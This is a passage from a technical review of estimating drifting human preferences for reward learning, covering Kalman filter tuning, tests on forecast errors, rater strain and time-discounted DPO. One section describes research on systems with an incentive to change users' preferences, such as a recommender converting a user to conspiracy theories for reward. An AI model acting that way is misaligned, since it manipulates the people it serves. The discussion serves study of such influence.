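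In the second quarter of 2020, the estimated shock to US output was 9 to 10 times Holston and colleagues' threshold for an outlier, and it caused large swings in the original filter's estimates of the hidden rates. They therefore allowed the noise to be larger in the pandemic years and estimated how much larger. They chose not to drop those years because that would have understated the uncertainty. A developer who knows that a bug spoiled a month of ratings can similarly estimate a separate R for that month. Otherwise, a few extreme ratings may distort R and Q for the whole record.

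The natural rate is hard to estimate even with correct values of Q and R. Fiorentini, Galesi and colleagues (2026), in *Unobservable no more*, show that the uncertainty becomes unlimited if output does not respond to interest rates, or if inflation does not respond to output. Both responses are weak in practice. In their estimates from data up to early 2025, most of the uncertainty came from inferring the hidden rate, and much less from not knowing the model's parameters. They narrowed the range considerably by assuming that the actual rate tends to return to the natural one.

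A reward learner has the same problem when ratings hardly depend on some quality of a reply. If every reply is equally polite, no estimate of Q will show how much the person values politeness now, so the developer needs to include some ruder replies.

### Using the correlations between forecast errors

Maximum likelihood requires running the filter once for each trial ratio. A quicker method is to run the filter once with any reasonable gain and examine its forecast errors. These errors are uncorrelated if the gain is right. Otherwise, their variance and correlations depend on Q and R in a known way, and ordinary least squares can solve for both.

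The simplest case uses a gain of 1, so each forecast is the previous rating and the forecast errors are the weekly changes. The formulas for their variance and covariance then give Q directly. But with 100 weekly ratings, the estimate of Q has a standard error of about 0.28, 28 times the true value in the running example, so almost half the estimates would be negative. The best possible standard error from the same ratings is about 0.01. This calculation is less precise because it uses only neighbouring weeks, and most of the evidence about slow drift is in changes over many weeks. Using a smaller gain and correlations at longer gaps recovers some of the lost precision. The method suits long records from sensors better than short records from people.

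*An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Ito, Noda and Wada, 2017) replaces the filter with a regression that estimates the whole path of the hidden state at once. For given variances, the regression gives the same result as the Kalman smoother, and the paper reports that the pile-up problem is negligible. The regression still needs values for the variances, and its accuracy depends on choosing a version that suits the signal-to-noise ratio.

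### Pooling people and fixing R

A standard error of 0.01 from 100 ratings is as large as Q itself, so no method can estimate one person's slow drift well from so few ratings. Pooling ratings from several people helps if they share the same Q and R. The developer adds up their log-likelihoods for each trial pair of Q and R and keeps the pair with the highest total. Each person's preference can still differ and follow its own path.

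The table shows roughly how many people different designs need for a standard error of 0.0024, about a quarter of the running example's Q. In the last row, the developer already knows R from asking people the same question again at short intervals.

| Ratings from each person | People | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 20, weekly | 420 | 8,400 |
| 50, weekly | 50 | 2,500 |
| 100, weekly | 19 | 1,900 |
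| 2, a year apart, with R known | 840 | 1,680 |

Twenty weekly ratings contain so little drift that the developer needs more than three times as many ratings in total as with fifty.

Fixing R in advance matters most when each person gives very few answers. With only two ratings a year apart, drift cannot be separated from noise unless R is known, and an error of 0.05 in R would shift the estimate of Q by about 0.002. With 50 weekly ratings per person, the ratings already determine R fairly well, so knowing it exactly would hardly improve the estimate of Q. The repeated ratings used to estimate R should be collected on different days, so that R includes variation from daily moods.

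Pooling also guards against finding types of people who do not exist. Suppose everyone in a group has Q = 0.01 and gives 50 ratings. If the developer estimates Q separately for each person, about a third of the estimates will be zero even with a random start, and some of the others will be far too high. The group would seem to contain people with fixed preferences and people with unstable ones, although everyone's preferences drift at the same rate.

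### Priors on Q

A Bayesian analysis combines the ratings with a prior, a distribution describing which values of Q are plausible before seeing the ratings. Ito and colleagues note that several economists prefer this approach partly because it is less likely to suffer from pile-up. Maximum likelihood gives the single best-fitting value, while a Bayesian analysis can average over every value that fits reasonably well. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) similarly notes that published estimates of the natural rate typically depend on one set of parameter values, although the data are compatible with many others.

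Suppose a developer considers Q = 0 and Q = 0.01 equally likely for a new user, and the likelihood estimate of Q from 50 ratings, with a random start, is zero. Based on the frequencies in Stock and Watson's table, the probability that the user's preference is fixed rises from 50 to 65 per cent. The average value of Q is then 0.0035, which gives a gain of 0.057. If Q is really 0.01, this gain leads to an error variance of 0.109, not much worse than the best possible 0.095. If the preference never changes, the error variance is 0.030, compared with 0.020 for a plain average of the 50 ratings. This small increase is worth accepting because the plain average's error grows if the preference drifts.

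The prior can also make stable preferences appear to drift. If it rules out values of Q near zero, the estimate will be positive for everyone, and a few ratings can't correct it. The survey panels provide some basis for a prior, but data from other users of the same system are a better source. A hierarchical model, like the one Schramm used for repeated choices, estimates how Q varies across users and uses that distribution as the prior for each user.

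For a user with few answers, such a model relies almost entirely on the group. Suppose Q averages 0.01 across users, with a standard deviation of 0.005. By a rough calculation, a user's own ratings get about 1 per cent of the weight in estimating their Q after 20 weeks, 8 per cent after 50 weeks and 20 per cent after 100. Measurement noise, R, is much easier to estimate for each user, since 50 ratings give a standard error of about 0.2. A developer can therefore adjust R for each person within the first year, while keeping Q close to the group's value for much longer.

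## Testing whether an apparent change is real

An estimate of Q describes how fast preferences usually drift, but it isn't enough to tell whether a particular change in the feedback, such as a month in which ratings fall by half a point, comes from drift or from something else. Forecast errors are the easiest evidence to start with, because the filter already produces one for every answer.

### Correlation between forecast errors

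Let e be the gap between the preference and the forecast just before a rating, with actual variance P, and let n be the error in the rating, with variance R. The forecast error is v = e + n. The learner then moves its estimate by Kv while the preference moves by the week's change, w, so the next gap is

e − Kv + w = (1 − K)e − Kn + w.

The next forecast error is this gap plus a new rating error. Since w and the new rating error are independent of everything earlier, the covariance between one forecast error and the next is

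(1 − K)P − KR.

The first term comes from the part of the gap that the learner has not yet closed, which pushes the next forecast error in the same direction. The second comes from the rating error that the learner has included in its estimate, which pushes the next forecast error the other way. The two terms cancel at the best gain, K = P/(P + R).

In the weekly example, a gain of 0.01 gives a correlation of about +0.33 between successive forecast errors, and a gain of 0.39 gives about −0.19. A positive correlation means that the learner updates too slowly, and a negative one means that it updates too fast. *Physics constrained learning of stochastic characteristics* (Ala, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for systems with several hidden states. For a single preference, the formula implies that the correlation is multiplied by 1 − K, where K is the gain, for each extra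 week between the two errors. With a gain of 0.01, the correlation is still +0.30 when the errors are ten weeks apart, while with a gain of 0.39 it is close to zero at five weeks.

*On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering* (Mehra, 1970) introduced a correlation test of whether a filter is working optimally. If it is, the correlations computed from N forecast errors should scatter around zero with a variance of 1/N, so with 100 ratings, a correlation beyond about ±0.2 suggests that the filter is not optimal. Detecting a true correlation of +0.33 with 80 per cent probability takes about 70 ratings, and detecting one of −0.19 takes more than 200. Doubling or halving the best gain produces a correlation of only about 0.07 in size, which takes about 1,600 ratings to detect from neighbouring weeks alone. However, an error of that size in the gain reduces accuracy only slightly.

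Tests that combine several time gaps do better. Matisko (2013), in *Estimation of the stochastic properties of controlled systems*, compared some of them on two wrongly tuned filters tracking a simulated system with three hidden states. Adding up the squared correlations detected the two bad filters in 33 and 21 per cent of runs with 200 observations, and in 86 and 64 per cent of runs with 1,000. Checking whether past forecast errors help to predict the next one raised the rates to 55 and 36 per cent with 200 observations, and to 98 and 94 per cent with 1,000. One person's ratings will rarely be enough for either test, so a developer would normally pool forecast errors across people.

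A low gain is also hard to detect early, because its errors take years to build up. If a learner with an accurate estimate switches to a gain of 0.01, the correlation starts at 0.09 and reaches 0.19 after 22 weeks and 0.26 after a year. If the developer chose Q and R by maximum likelihood, the forecast errors in the same data will look nearly uncorrelated, because this method tends to select gains that make them so. Testing on later ratings, or on ratings from other people, is fairer.

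### The size of forecast errors

Correlations test only the gain, and Mohan and colleagues warn that the gain can be right even when both variances are wrong. The check for this is to divide each squared forecast error by F, the variance the filter assigned to it, and average the results. If the variances are right, the average should be close to 1, with a standard error of √(2/N) for N ratings, or 0.14 for 100 ratings.

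The table applies both checks to the mistakes discussed earlier, in the weekly example.

| Assumed Q | Assumed R | Mistake | Correlation one week apart | Average of v²/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | None | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | Q too high | −0.19 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | R too low | −0.19 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | Q too low | +0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | R too high | +0.33 | 0.015 |
| 0.04 | 4 | Both four times too high | 0 | 0.25 |
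| 0.032 | 0.64 | Q too high, R too low | −0.08 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the filter's error bars around the preference happen to be correct, so even checking them against a record of the true preference would not have revealed the mistake. The size check would usually reveal it with 100 ratings. However, a few extreme ratings can dominate the average, and the duplicate ratings in PRISM suggest this might happen, so it is useful to check the median too. If the errors are Gaussian, half of the v²/F values should fall below 0.45.

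Both checks are weaker when the feedback is a choice between two replies. If the learner expects A and B to be equally likely, the forecast error is always +0.5 or −0.5. Its square is always 0.25, which is the variance the learner expects, so the size check passes whatever the person wants. The size check works only on pairs where the learner makes a confident prediction. If the learner predicts A with 90 per cent confidence and people choose A 80 per cent of the time, the average of v²/F is 1.9. The correlation is weaker because each choice provides little information. Suppose an estimate barely moves and misses the true difference in reward by an amount with variance 0.5. Successive forecast errors would have a correlation of 0.33 for ratings but only about 0.12 for close choices, so the correlation check would need around seven times as many answers for close choices.

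### Correlated errors with the right gain

Forecast errors can be positively correlated even when the gain is not too low. The formula assumes that rating errors are independent, which fails if a bad mood lasts more than a week. Suppose successive rating errors have a correlation of 0.3, and the learner uses the usual gain of 0.095. Its successive forecast errors then have a correlation of +0.27. A developer who followed the rule would raise the gain, and the learner would respond more to moods. Correlations at longer gaps distinguish the two cases. If moods are the cause, the correlation falls to +0.06 at two weeks and to about zero at three, whereas with a gain of 0.01, which is too low, it would still be above +0.3.

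The weekly changes in the preference might also be correlated. Someone who is gradually coming to like shorter replies will probably like them a little more next week. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) links correlated forecast errors to correlated process noise of this kind, and adapts the filter's model of the changes until the errors are no longer correlated. In the example of shorter replies, the developer could add the direction of change to the hidden state.

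Uncorrelated errors do not always show that a filter is optimal. *On innovation sequence testing of the Kalman filter* (Boozer and McDaniel, 1972) gives counterexamples. In the local-level model, only the optimal gain removes the correlation, but this is not guaranteed in models with several hidden states.

### A sudden break

A person might change their mind in a week and then hold the new view for years. After a jump of 2 points, the weekly filter's forecast errors on the next three ratings average 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6 points, respectively. The typical error is about 1 point even without a jump, so no single rating reveals the change. But the first ten errors after the jump average 1.3 points, compared with about a third of a point typically expected from chance alone.

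Drift also produces such runs, so finding one doesn't prove a break. Stock and Watson use tests for breaks to estimate how fast a series drifts. The overall pattern of ratings is more informative. Over 100 weeks, ordinary drift and rating errors typically make the averages of the two halves differ by about 0.6 points. A difference of 2 points would be surprising without a jump, but a difference of 1 would not. The ratings should also be level on either side of a jump, whereas drift continues within each half. A developer can fit one model with a jump and another with drift, then compare how well they predict later ratings. Because the developer picks the date of the jump after seeing the data, the threshold for a convincing result should come from simulated ratings with drift but no jump.

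The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Permanently raising Q in response to one event would make the learner overreact to noise in the ratings for years. If the developer instead adds a variance of 4 to the learner's uncertainty at the date of a 2-point jump, the gain rises to 0.80 for the next rating and then falls back towards 0.095.

If a filter does not account for the break, its estimates can be wrong for a long time. Buncic argues that this happened after the financial crisis to the estimates of US trend growth from Holston and colleagues' 2017 model. Output fell sharply and the estimates stayed low for years, although median growth in the expansion that began in 2009 was only about a quarter of a percentage point lower than in the previous expansion. Unusual data at the start of a sample can also distort estimates. US growth averaged 6 per cent a year in the early 1960s,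 and the estimate of trend growth for 1961 ranged from about 3 to 6 per cent depending on the year Buncic started the sample.

### Noisier answers

Ratings can also start to vary more because the person has become careless. The two checks on forecast errors distinguish this from faster drift. If the noise variance R rises from 1 to 4 while the learner keeps its gain of 0.095, the average of v²/F rises to 3.9, but the correlation between successive errors stays near zero, at −0.04. If the drift variance Q rises from 0.01 to 0.25 instead, the average rises to 2.2 and the correlation to +0.49. Repeating questions within a session tests for carelessness more directly. This is especially useful when the feedback consists of choices, because noisier choices shrink every estimated difference in reward towards zero.

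Macroeconomists have argued over the same problem. In *Evolving Post-World War II U.S. Inflation Dynamics* (2001), Cogley and Sargent fitted a model whose coefficients could drift but whose shock variance was constant. They concluded that the behaviour of US inflation had changed, with the effects of shocks lasting longer in the 1970s than later. Christopher Sims objected that the shocks had been larger in some periods than in others, and that assuming constant variance could make this look like drift in the coefficients.

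Cogley and Sargent responded in *Drifts and Volatilities* (2005) with a model in which both the coefficients and the variances of the shocks could change. They found that the shocks had indeed been unusually large in the late 1970s, but inflation had also become more persistent in the 1970s and less so afterwards. They also showed that most standard tests for constant coefficients would often miss the kind of drift they had estimated. Sims and Zha reached the opposite conclusion in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?* (2006). Their best-fitting model allowed only the variances of the shocks to change.

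The exchange did not settle how much the coefficients had drifted, but Sims's objection to the first model was sound. A learner that re-estimates Q while holding R constant has the same weakness. Letting both Q and R vary removes that bias but requires more data. Unlike the economists, who could not rerun a quarter of the US economy, a developer can collect the same feedback twice to measure its noise.

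### A change in the raters or the task

Comparing returning raters with newcomers shows how much of a change in pooled answers comes from turnover. Suppose the share of answers favouring shorter replies fell from 70 per cent in January to 55 per cent in June, and half of the June raters were new. Returning raters chose the shorter reply 70 per cent of the time in January and 68 per cent in June, while newcomers chose it 42 per cent of the time. Of the 15-point fall, 1 point comes from returning raters answering differently and 14 points come from newcomers replacing raters who left.

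If the developer doesn't have rater identities, they can still look for abrupt shifts on the dates when a vendor or recruitment policy changed. Returning raters are also an imperfect guide, because those who stay may have the most stable preferences, as in the survey panels.

New instructions, a new interface or a harder mix of prompts can affect all raters at once, producing breaks in many individuals' ratings on the same date. If a developer tests 200 raters for a break at the 5 per cent level, about 10 will show one by chance, scattered across the year. Thirty breaks in the week of a new rubric would suggest that the rubric caused them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend checking for change points around rubric updates, new model versions and changes in vendor policy before attributing a shift to the raters themselves. A developer can measure the effect of new instructions directly by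 keeping a randomly chosen group of raters on the old ones for a few weeks.

### Conditions that raters share

These controls could miss the effects of sustained strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strained raters come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If strain affects 20 per cent of the answers and raises the chance of choosing such a reply by 15 percentage points, the overall share of answers favouring such replies rises by 3 points.

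A 3-point shift from an even split gives the favoured reply a reward advantage of about 0.12. Training the language model against the reward can enlarge the shift. In the idealised formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, the odds of producing the favoured reply rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds would more than triple. Testing the reward model on further answers from the same raters would not reveal the bias, because those answers contain it too.

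Shared conditions also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group. These raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. A 3-point shift is nearly two standard errors if all 1,000 answers are independent, but less than half a standard error if they are worth only 48. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

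The audit proposal, published in September 2026, makes five predictions.

1. The longer raters work with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Models trained on affected feedback show the validating style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of raters, working under different conditions, differ most on trauma-related prompts.
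4. On distressing prompts, affected models validate the user's feelings much more than they redirect the user towards practical help.
5. On prompts at the border between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models tend to offer support.

Only the first prediction is about the raters themselves, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others are about the finished models, and a developer could produce similar results by deliberately choosing a warm style. The planned pilot, which uses 200 prompts and three versions of one open model, is meant to test whether the proposed measures of style work. It cannot show that strain caused any difference.

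No direct evidence supports the hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw on reports of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, and acknowledge that little is known about people who compare chatbot replies. They say that stable answers over time, after allowing for topic, model version and rubric, would count against the idea. A company with the records could check whether the shift follows each rater's exposure to distressing work and fades after a break from it. A lasting change in taste should not show this pattern. Even then, the shift might be due to changes in the rater's assigned tasks that coincided with the exposure. Randomly assigning working conditions would give more convincing evidence, but exposing people to distress for this purpose would need ethical review.

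### A real change that the system caused

The remaining possibility is that the system really did change the preference. Forecast errors cannot reveal whether the system was the cause, because they depend only on how the preference moves. A 0.1-point rise after a conversation with a friend produces the same ratings as a 0.1-point rise after a conversation with the chatbot.

The learner's influence on the person can even make the learner look better. Suppose each week the person's preference moves a tenth of the way towards the learner's estimate, in addition to the usual drift. With the usual gain of 0.095, the error variance falls from 0.095 to 0.051, because the person comes to agree with the learner. Successive forecast errors have a correlation of −0.04, far too small to notice in 100 ratings. A developer who did notice it and followed the rule would lower the gain, making the learner's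 estimate respond even less to the person's ratings.

Carroll and colleagues show how a system could have an incentive to exert such influence. In one example, a recommender can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob initially gives the first exposure a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer who gives each later one +100. A system that adds up the rewards as Bob experiences them gets more reward by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Planning over a shorter period doesn't remove the problem in general, since clickbait brings reward immediately and reduces the user's trust only later.

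A system that serves only Bob's initial preferences avoids this conversion, but if Bob already believes the theories, it has an incentive to keep him believing them. Retraining on fresh feedback may not help, because Bob would sincerely repeat the preference the system had preserved. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small constructed cases, which show that the incentive can exist but not how often deployed systems change what people want.

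Experiments on choice blindness provide evidence that false information about past choices can change preferences. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a study in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected before they explained. Most didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring that face. When participants saw the same pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93 per cent of the time after normal trials but 56 per cent after swapped ones. If the 7 per cent of reversals after normal trials were all errors, the formula for repeated choices implies that the swap reversed about 43 per cent of preferences.

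The same group tried the method on political opinions in the final weeks of the 2010 Swedish election campaign. People answered 12 questions on which the two coalitions disagreed, and the experimenters secretly altered the answers to favour the other side. Participants noticed only 20 per cent of the changes. After defending the altered answers and seeing the total, 10 per cent switched firmly from one coalition to the other, and another 22 per cent went from firm support to undecided. Johansson and colleagues measured voting intentions straight afterwards, so the study doesn't show that anyone voted differently. An assistant that wrongly tells users what they preferred last time might have a similar effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

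The card trick also solved a statistical problem in earlier studies, which had people rate several items, choose between two with similar ratings, and then rate everything again. The chosen item usually moved further ahead, apparently because choosing it had made people like it more. But researchers often removed participants whose choice contradicted their first ratings. The original 1956 study removed 21 per cent of its participants for this reason. Chen and Risen pointed out that this leaves the people who preferred the chosen item more strongly from the start, so the gap can look wider even if nobody's preferences changed. A developer who removes inconsistent raters before measuring drift risks the same mistake. In the face experiment, the experimenters decided which choices to swap, and the normal trials showed how often people would have changed their answer anyway.

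An estimated preference can also change because the system's behaviour changed, even when the preference itself did not. Buncic makes this criticism of estimates of the natural rate of interest, whose drift he had already found to be largely spurious. The filter calculates the natural rate as a weighted average of past data, including the policy rate that the central bank sets, so a change in the policy rate is "mechanically transferred" to the estimate. It is then impossible to tell from the estimate whether the policy rate is low because the natural rate is low, or the reverse. A reward learner that counts every accepted reply as approval has the same problem. If it serves only short replies and the user reads them, the record will show a growing taste for short replies, regardless of what the user would have chosen from a wider range.

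### What a comparison group adds

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's reward function with how it would have evolved if the system had taken no action. Nobody can observe both histories for one person, but a randomized experiment can estimate the influence on a group. The developer randomly chooses which users are offered the adaptive system, then asks those with and without it the same questions at the start and the end. News, seasons and being questioned should affect both groups similarly, so a difference in how their preferences change is evidence of influence.

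In the weekly example, one person's change over 22 weeks has a variance of 2.22, mostly from rating error. With about 390 people in each group, a test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.3 points. Comparing averages would miss a system that pushes some people's preferences up and others' down. Comparing squared changes would detect this, but would need about 4,200 people in each group if the system's influence adds 0.2 to the variance of the changes. Recording which way the system's estimate or recommendations leaned for each person, and testing whether preferences moved that way, is more efficient. For the comparison group, the developer can calculate the recommendations without showing them.

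If the comparison group uses a chatbot that does not adapt to its users, the experiment measures the effect of adaptation but not the effect of using a chatbot at all. Users in different groups may also talk to each other and spread the chatbot's influence, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller.

Measuring an effect doesn't show whether the influence is acceptable, since tutors and therapy chatbots are partly meant to change what people want. Carroll and colleagues consider a strict standard under which a system is acceptable only if it does at least as well as inaction according to every reward function the person might come to have. In some of their examples, including Bob's, only inaction meets that standard.

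### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, except that the developer has to set up the repeated questions and the comparison group before the change appears.

1. Look in the logs for a new interface, model version, rubric or group of raters on the date of the change.
2. Repeat the analysis with returning raters and unchanged questions only.
3. Compare answers repeated within a session before and after the change, to see whether noise has risen.
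4. Check the correlation and size of forecast errors on data that played no part in estimating Q and R.
5. Compare a jump with gradual drift, and see whether different people's jumps share a date.
6. Compare raters who work under different conditions, treating those who share conditions as a cluster.
7. Compare users of the adaptive system with the randomly chosen comparison group before attributing the remaining change to the users alone.

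## Weighting old and new feedback in training

Once the checks indicate a real change, or fail to rule one out, the developer must decide how much weight to give older feedback. A learner can weight all feedback equally, discount it by age, use only a recent window, restart after detecting a change, or track the preference with a state-space model.

The table compares the first four in the weekly example, after 100 ratings with R = 1. In the first column the preference drifts with Q = 0.01. In the second it stays fixed except for one 2-point jump, followed by ten ratings. In the third it never changes.

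| Method | Error with steady drift | Error ten ratings after a jump | Error with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.34 | 3.25 | 0.010 |
| Discount by 0.905 a week | 0.095 | 0.59 | 0.050 |
| Window of 17 weeks | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.059 |
| Restart at the jump | 0.34 (no restart) | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The figures are expected squared errors. A state-space model can match the best figure in each column, but only if the developer gives it the right Q and R and, for the second column, the date of the jump.

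Keeping all feedback suits ratings collected within a few days, or preferences the developer has good reason to think are fixed. Discounting older feedback suits steady drift, where it gives the same estimates as a Kalman filter whose gain has settled. A window does slightly worse under steady drift, even at its best length of 17 weeks, because it gives full weight to a 17-week-old rating and none to the next older one. A window suits long stable periods separated by jumps at unknown dates. Twenty weeks after the jump, the window has dropped every pre-jump rating and has an error of 0.059, compared with 0.12 for the discounted average.

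Restarting works best for large, rare jumps that the developer can date. A false alarm raises the error from 0.01 to 1, and the error then takes 20 more ratings to fall to 0.05. The full state-space model is worth the extra work when people miss weeks, when some preference weights drift faster than others, or when the assistant needs a measure of how uncertain its estimate is.

### Discounting in preference optimisation

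Son and colleagues presented a discounting method for language models, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), at ICML 2025. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO calculates the reward of a reply from how much more likely the model has become to write it:

reward = τ × ln(chance under the trained model / chance under the starting model).

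A constant shared by both replies cancels when the learner compares them. The number τ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. With τ = 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely has a reward of 0.23, and one that has become half as likely has a reward of −0.07. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the first reply a 57 per cent chance of being preferred.

NS-DPO lets both rewards depend on the period t in which the person made the comparison:

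P(A over B at t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(t) − b(t)))).

It doesn't try to estimate the rewards in every period. It fits only the rewards at the present time T, and reduces the influence of each comparison according to its age:

loss = sum of γ^(T − 1 − t) × [−ln P(chosen reply over rejected reply at T)].

Here γ is the discount factor. Comparisons from the last training period have a weight of 1, and with γ = 0.95, those from 20 periods earlier have a weight of 0.36. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO. Computing the loss takes no more computation than in DPO, but the data must include dates.

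### Learning error, tracking error and the discount rule

Son and colleagues split the estimation error into a learning error, which comes from having a finite number of noisy comparisons, and a tracking error, which comes from older comparisons that reflect different preferences. In the weekly example, the learning error corresponds to the rating error and the tracking error corresponds to the lag.

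The analysis covers models whose log-probabilities depend linearly on d features of the prompt and reply. It assumes that every period supplies a similar amount of data, that the starting model produces varied enough replies, and that the developer knows a limit B on the total movement of the preference weights. The recommended discount factor is

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)).

With this choice, the regret (the reward lost at time T compared with the best possible model) is at most on the order of d × √B × n^(−1/4) for n comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Sixteen times as much data would halve this bound. Methods that assume fixed preferences have a faster rate, n^(−1/2).

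The bound can't hold for every pattern of change that the assumptions allow. Suppose preferences stay fixed until the last training period and then shift. Only that period's comparisons reflect the new preference, and the assumptions limit how many there are, so no learner could be sure what people now want. Yet the bound falls towards zero as older comparisons accumulate. The proof spreads the drift over all the periods, and that step fails when the drift comes at the end.

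If preferences keep drifting at the same rate, B grows in proportion to the length of the record, and the bound on regret rises with more data instead of falling. In the weekly example, preferences move by an average of 0.08 points a week, so B is about 8 after 100 weeks. With d = 1, the rule sets γ = 0.72, which gives an error variance of 0.18, compared with the best possible 0.095. The rule shows how the discount should change with the amount of data and drift, but developers shouldn't rely on the exact value it gives.

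### What the experiments tested

The first experiment used artificial data with 100 periods of 20 comparisons each. Eight preference weights stayed fixed for 33 periods, moved gradually to new values over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80 per cent of new comparisons correctly with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. A window of 33 periods reached similar accuracy but needed more training steps. Longer windows did worse because they included conflicting answers.

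The range of discount factors that worked well is wide partly because of the experiment's design. The preferences had stopped changing more than 30 periods before the test, so even a learner that heavily discounted old feedback had plenty of consistent recent data. The test would have been harder if the preferences had kept drifting.

In the other experiments, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. In one, they gradually replaced American answers to survey questions on global issues with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. They kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the US and the other country. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for methods that ignored time. Adding the time period to the prompt helped ordinary DPO very little. The simulated change was turnover rather than drift,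 since no American in the data had changed their mind.

The UltraFeedback experiment used 10,000 comparisons for training and 500 for testing. One reward model, PairRM, chose the preferred replies before a certain period, and another, ArmoRM, chose them afterwards. Son and colleagues varied the date of the switch and the share of comparisons on which the two models disagreed, from 50 to 100 per cent. NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 stayed above 50 per cent accuracy throughout. With late switches and high disagreement, it beat the methods that ignored time by up to 20 points across this experiment and the next. It performed about as well as DPO when disagreement was 70 per cent or less, and when there was no switch.

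The weights explain much of this result.

| Switch at period | Weight on new labels, all data equal | Weight on new labels, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If the two reward models disagree on everything and the switch comes at period 81, four fifths of the labels contradict the test. A learner that weights all labels equally will learn the old preference. With γ = 0.95, the new labels outweigh the old ones once 14 periods have passed since the switch. NS-DPO would also have failed with fewer periods than that, but the experiment didn't include a switch that recent.

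In the last experiment, 15,000 comparisons first favoured helpful replies and later favoured safe ones. NS-DPO again did better than DPO, by more than 10 points when the change was gradual. For this dataset, however, Son and colleagues set

γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − date of the change).

This formula gives comparisons from just before the change a weight of about 1 per cent or less. A change at period 81 would give γ = 0.76. A developer who knew the date could drop the earlier data or restart, so results that rely on this formula don't show how well NS-DPO handles a change at an unknown date.

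All the drift in these experiments was simulated, and in two of the three language-model datasets it came from switching the reward signal. The experiments show that discounting old labels helps when recent ones better match the test data, but not how often this happens with people. None of the experiments made recent labels noisier, as they might be when raters get tired. Discounting would then give more weight to the worse data.

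The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues offers some evidence from real people. They trained a model on each participant's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, errors rose with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. Newer data would probably have reduced the errors for those people, but the study lasted at most two weeks and didn't test discounting older answers.

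### What a discount factor of 0.95 assumes

With one answer per period, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a gain of 0.05 and a q of about 0.0026, close to the starting value of 0.002 a week that the survey panels suggest. At this q, the preference would typically move by a twentieth of the rating error each period.

But the UltraFeedback data had about 100 comparisons per period. If all 100 measured the same preference, their average would have a hundredth of the noise variance of one answer. The same factor would then correspond to a Q/R of only 0.000026 for a single answer. The comparisons actually concern different prompts, so the true figure is somewhere in between.

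A discount factor that works on one dataset can therefore be badly wrong on another. Suppose a developer collects 100 independent ratings each week for a preference with Q = 0.01 and R = 1. The weekly average has an error variance of 0.01, so q is 1 and the best discount factor is 0.38. If the developer kept a discount factor of 0.95, the error variance of the preference estimate would be 0.093 instead of 0.006, about 15 times as high.

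If preferences have not changed, the harm from discounting old feedback also depends on the amount of data. With γ = 0.95, 100 weekly ratings are equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted ones, and the error variance is 0.026 instead of 0.010. After ten years it would still be 0.026, while the variance of a plain average would have fallen to 0.002. The 10,000 UltraFeedback comparisons would be equivalent to about 3,900, which may have been enough to keep the lost precision from affecting the results noticeably. Son and colleagues conclude that NS-DPO does no harm when drift is negligible, but that may not be true for a single user who gives one rating a week.

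### Forgetting only what has changed

A single discount factor also reduces the weight of old feedback about every preference at the same rate. Someone who starts to want longer replies probably still wants accurate ones, but a learner that discounts all old feedback has to learn both preferences again. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes increasing uncertainty only about the features involved in a surprising error. This resembles adding process noise to only some of the weights in a Kalman filter.

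The method was tested on choosing among language-model replies in PRISM, with simulated reversals of some users' preferences. With moderate drift, it scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the reply with the best predicted rating. It also beat windows and uniform discounting by 3 to 10 points, and had no noticeable downside when preferences were stable.

PEARL responds quickly because its running average of each user's errors gives 70 per cent of the weight to the latest one. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy describe this as detecting a shift after one interaction, but a single slip would raise the average just as much as a real shift. The method adds uncertainty in about 40 per cent of interactions, so it can't be responding only to real changes. It is better described as cautious after surprises than as able to tell drift from noise.

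### Treating surprising answers as errors

Other methods start from the opposite assumption, that preferences are fixed and some labels are wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, suppose that a person forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that something then flips the recorded answer with probability ε. If p is the model's chance for the recorded choice before any flip, the chance of seeing that choice is

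(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

The flip probability varies between comparisons. A second, smaller model estimates it from the lengths of the replies, the predictability of their text, and the gap between their rewards. Training alternates between this model and the language model.

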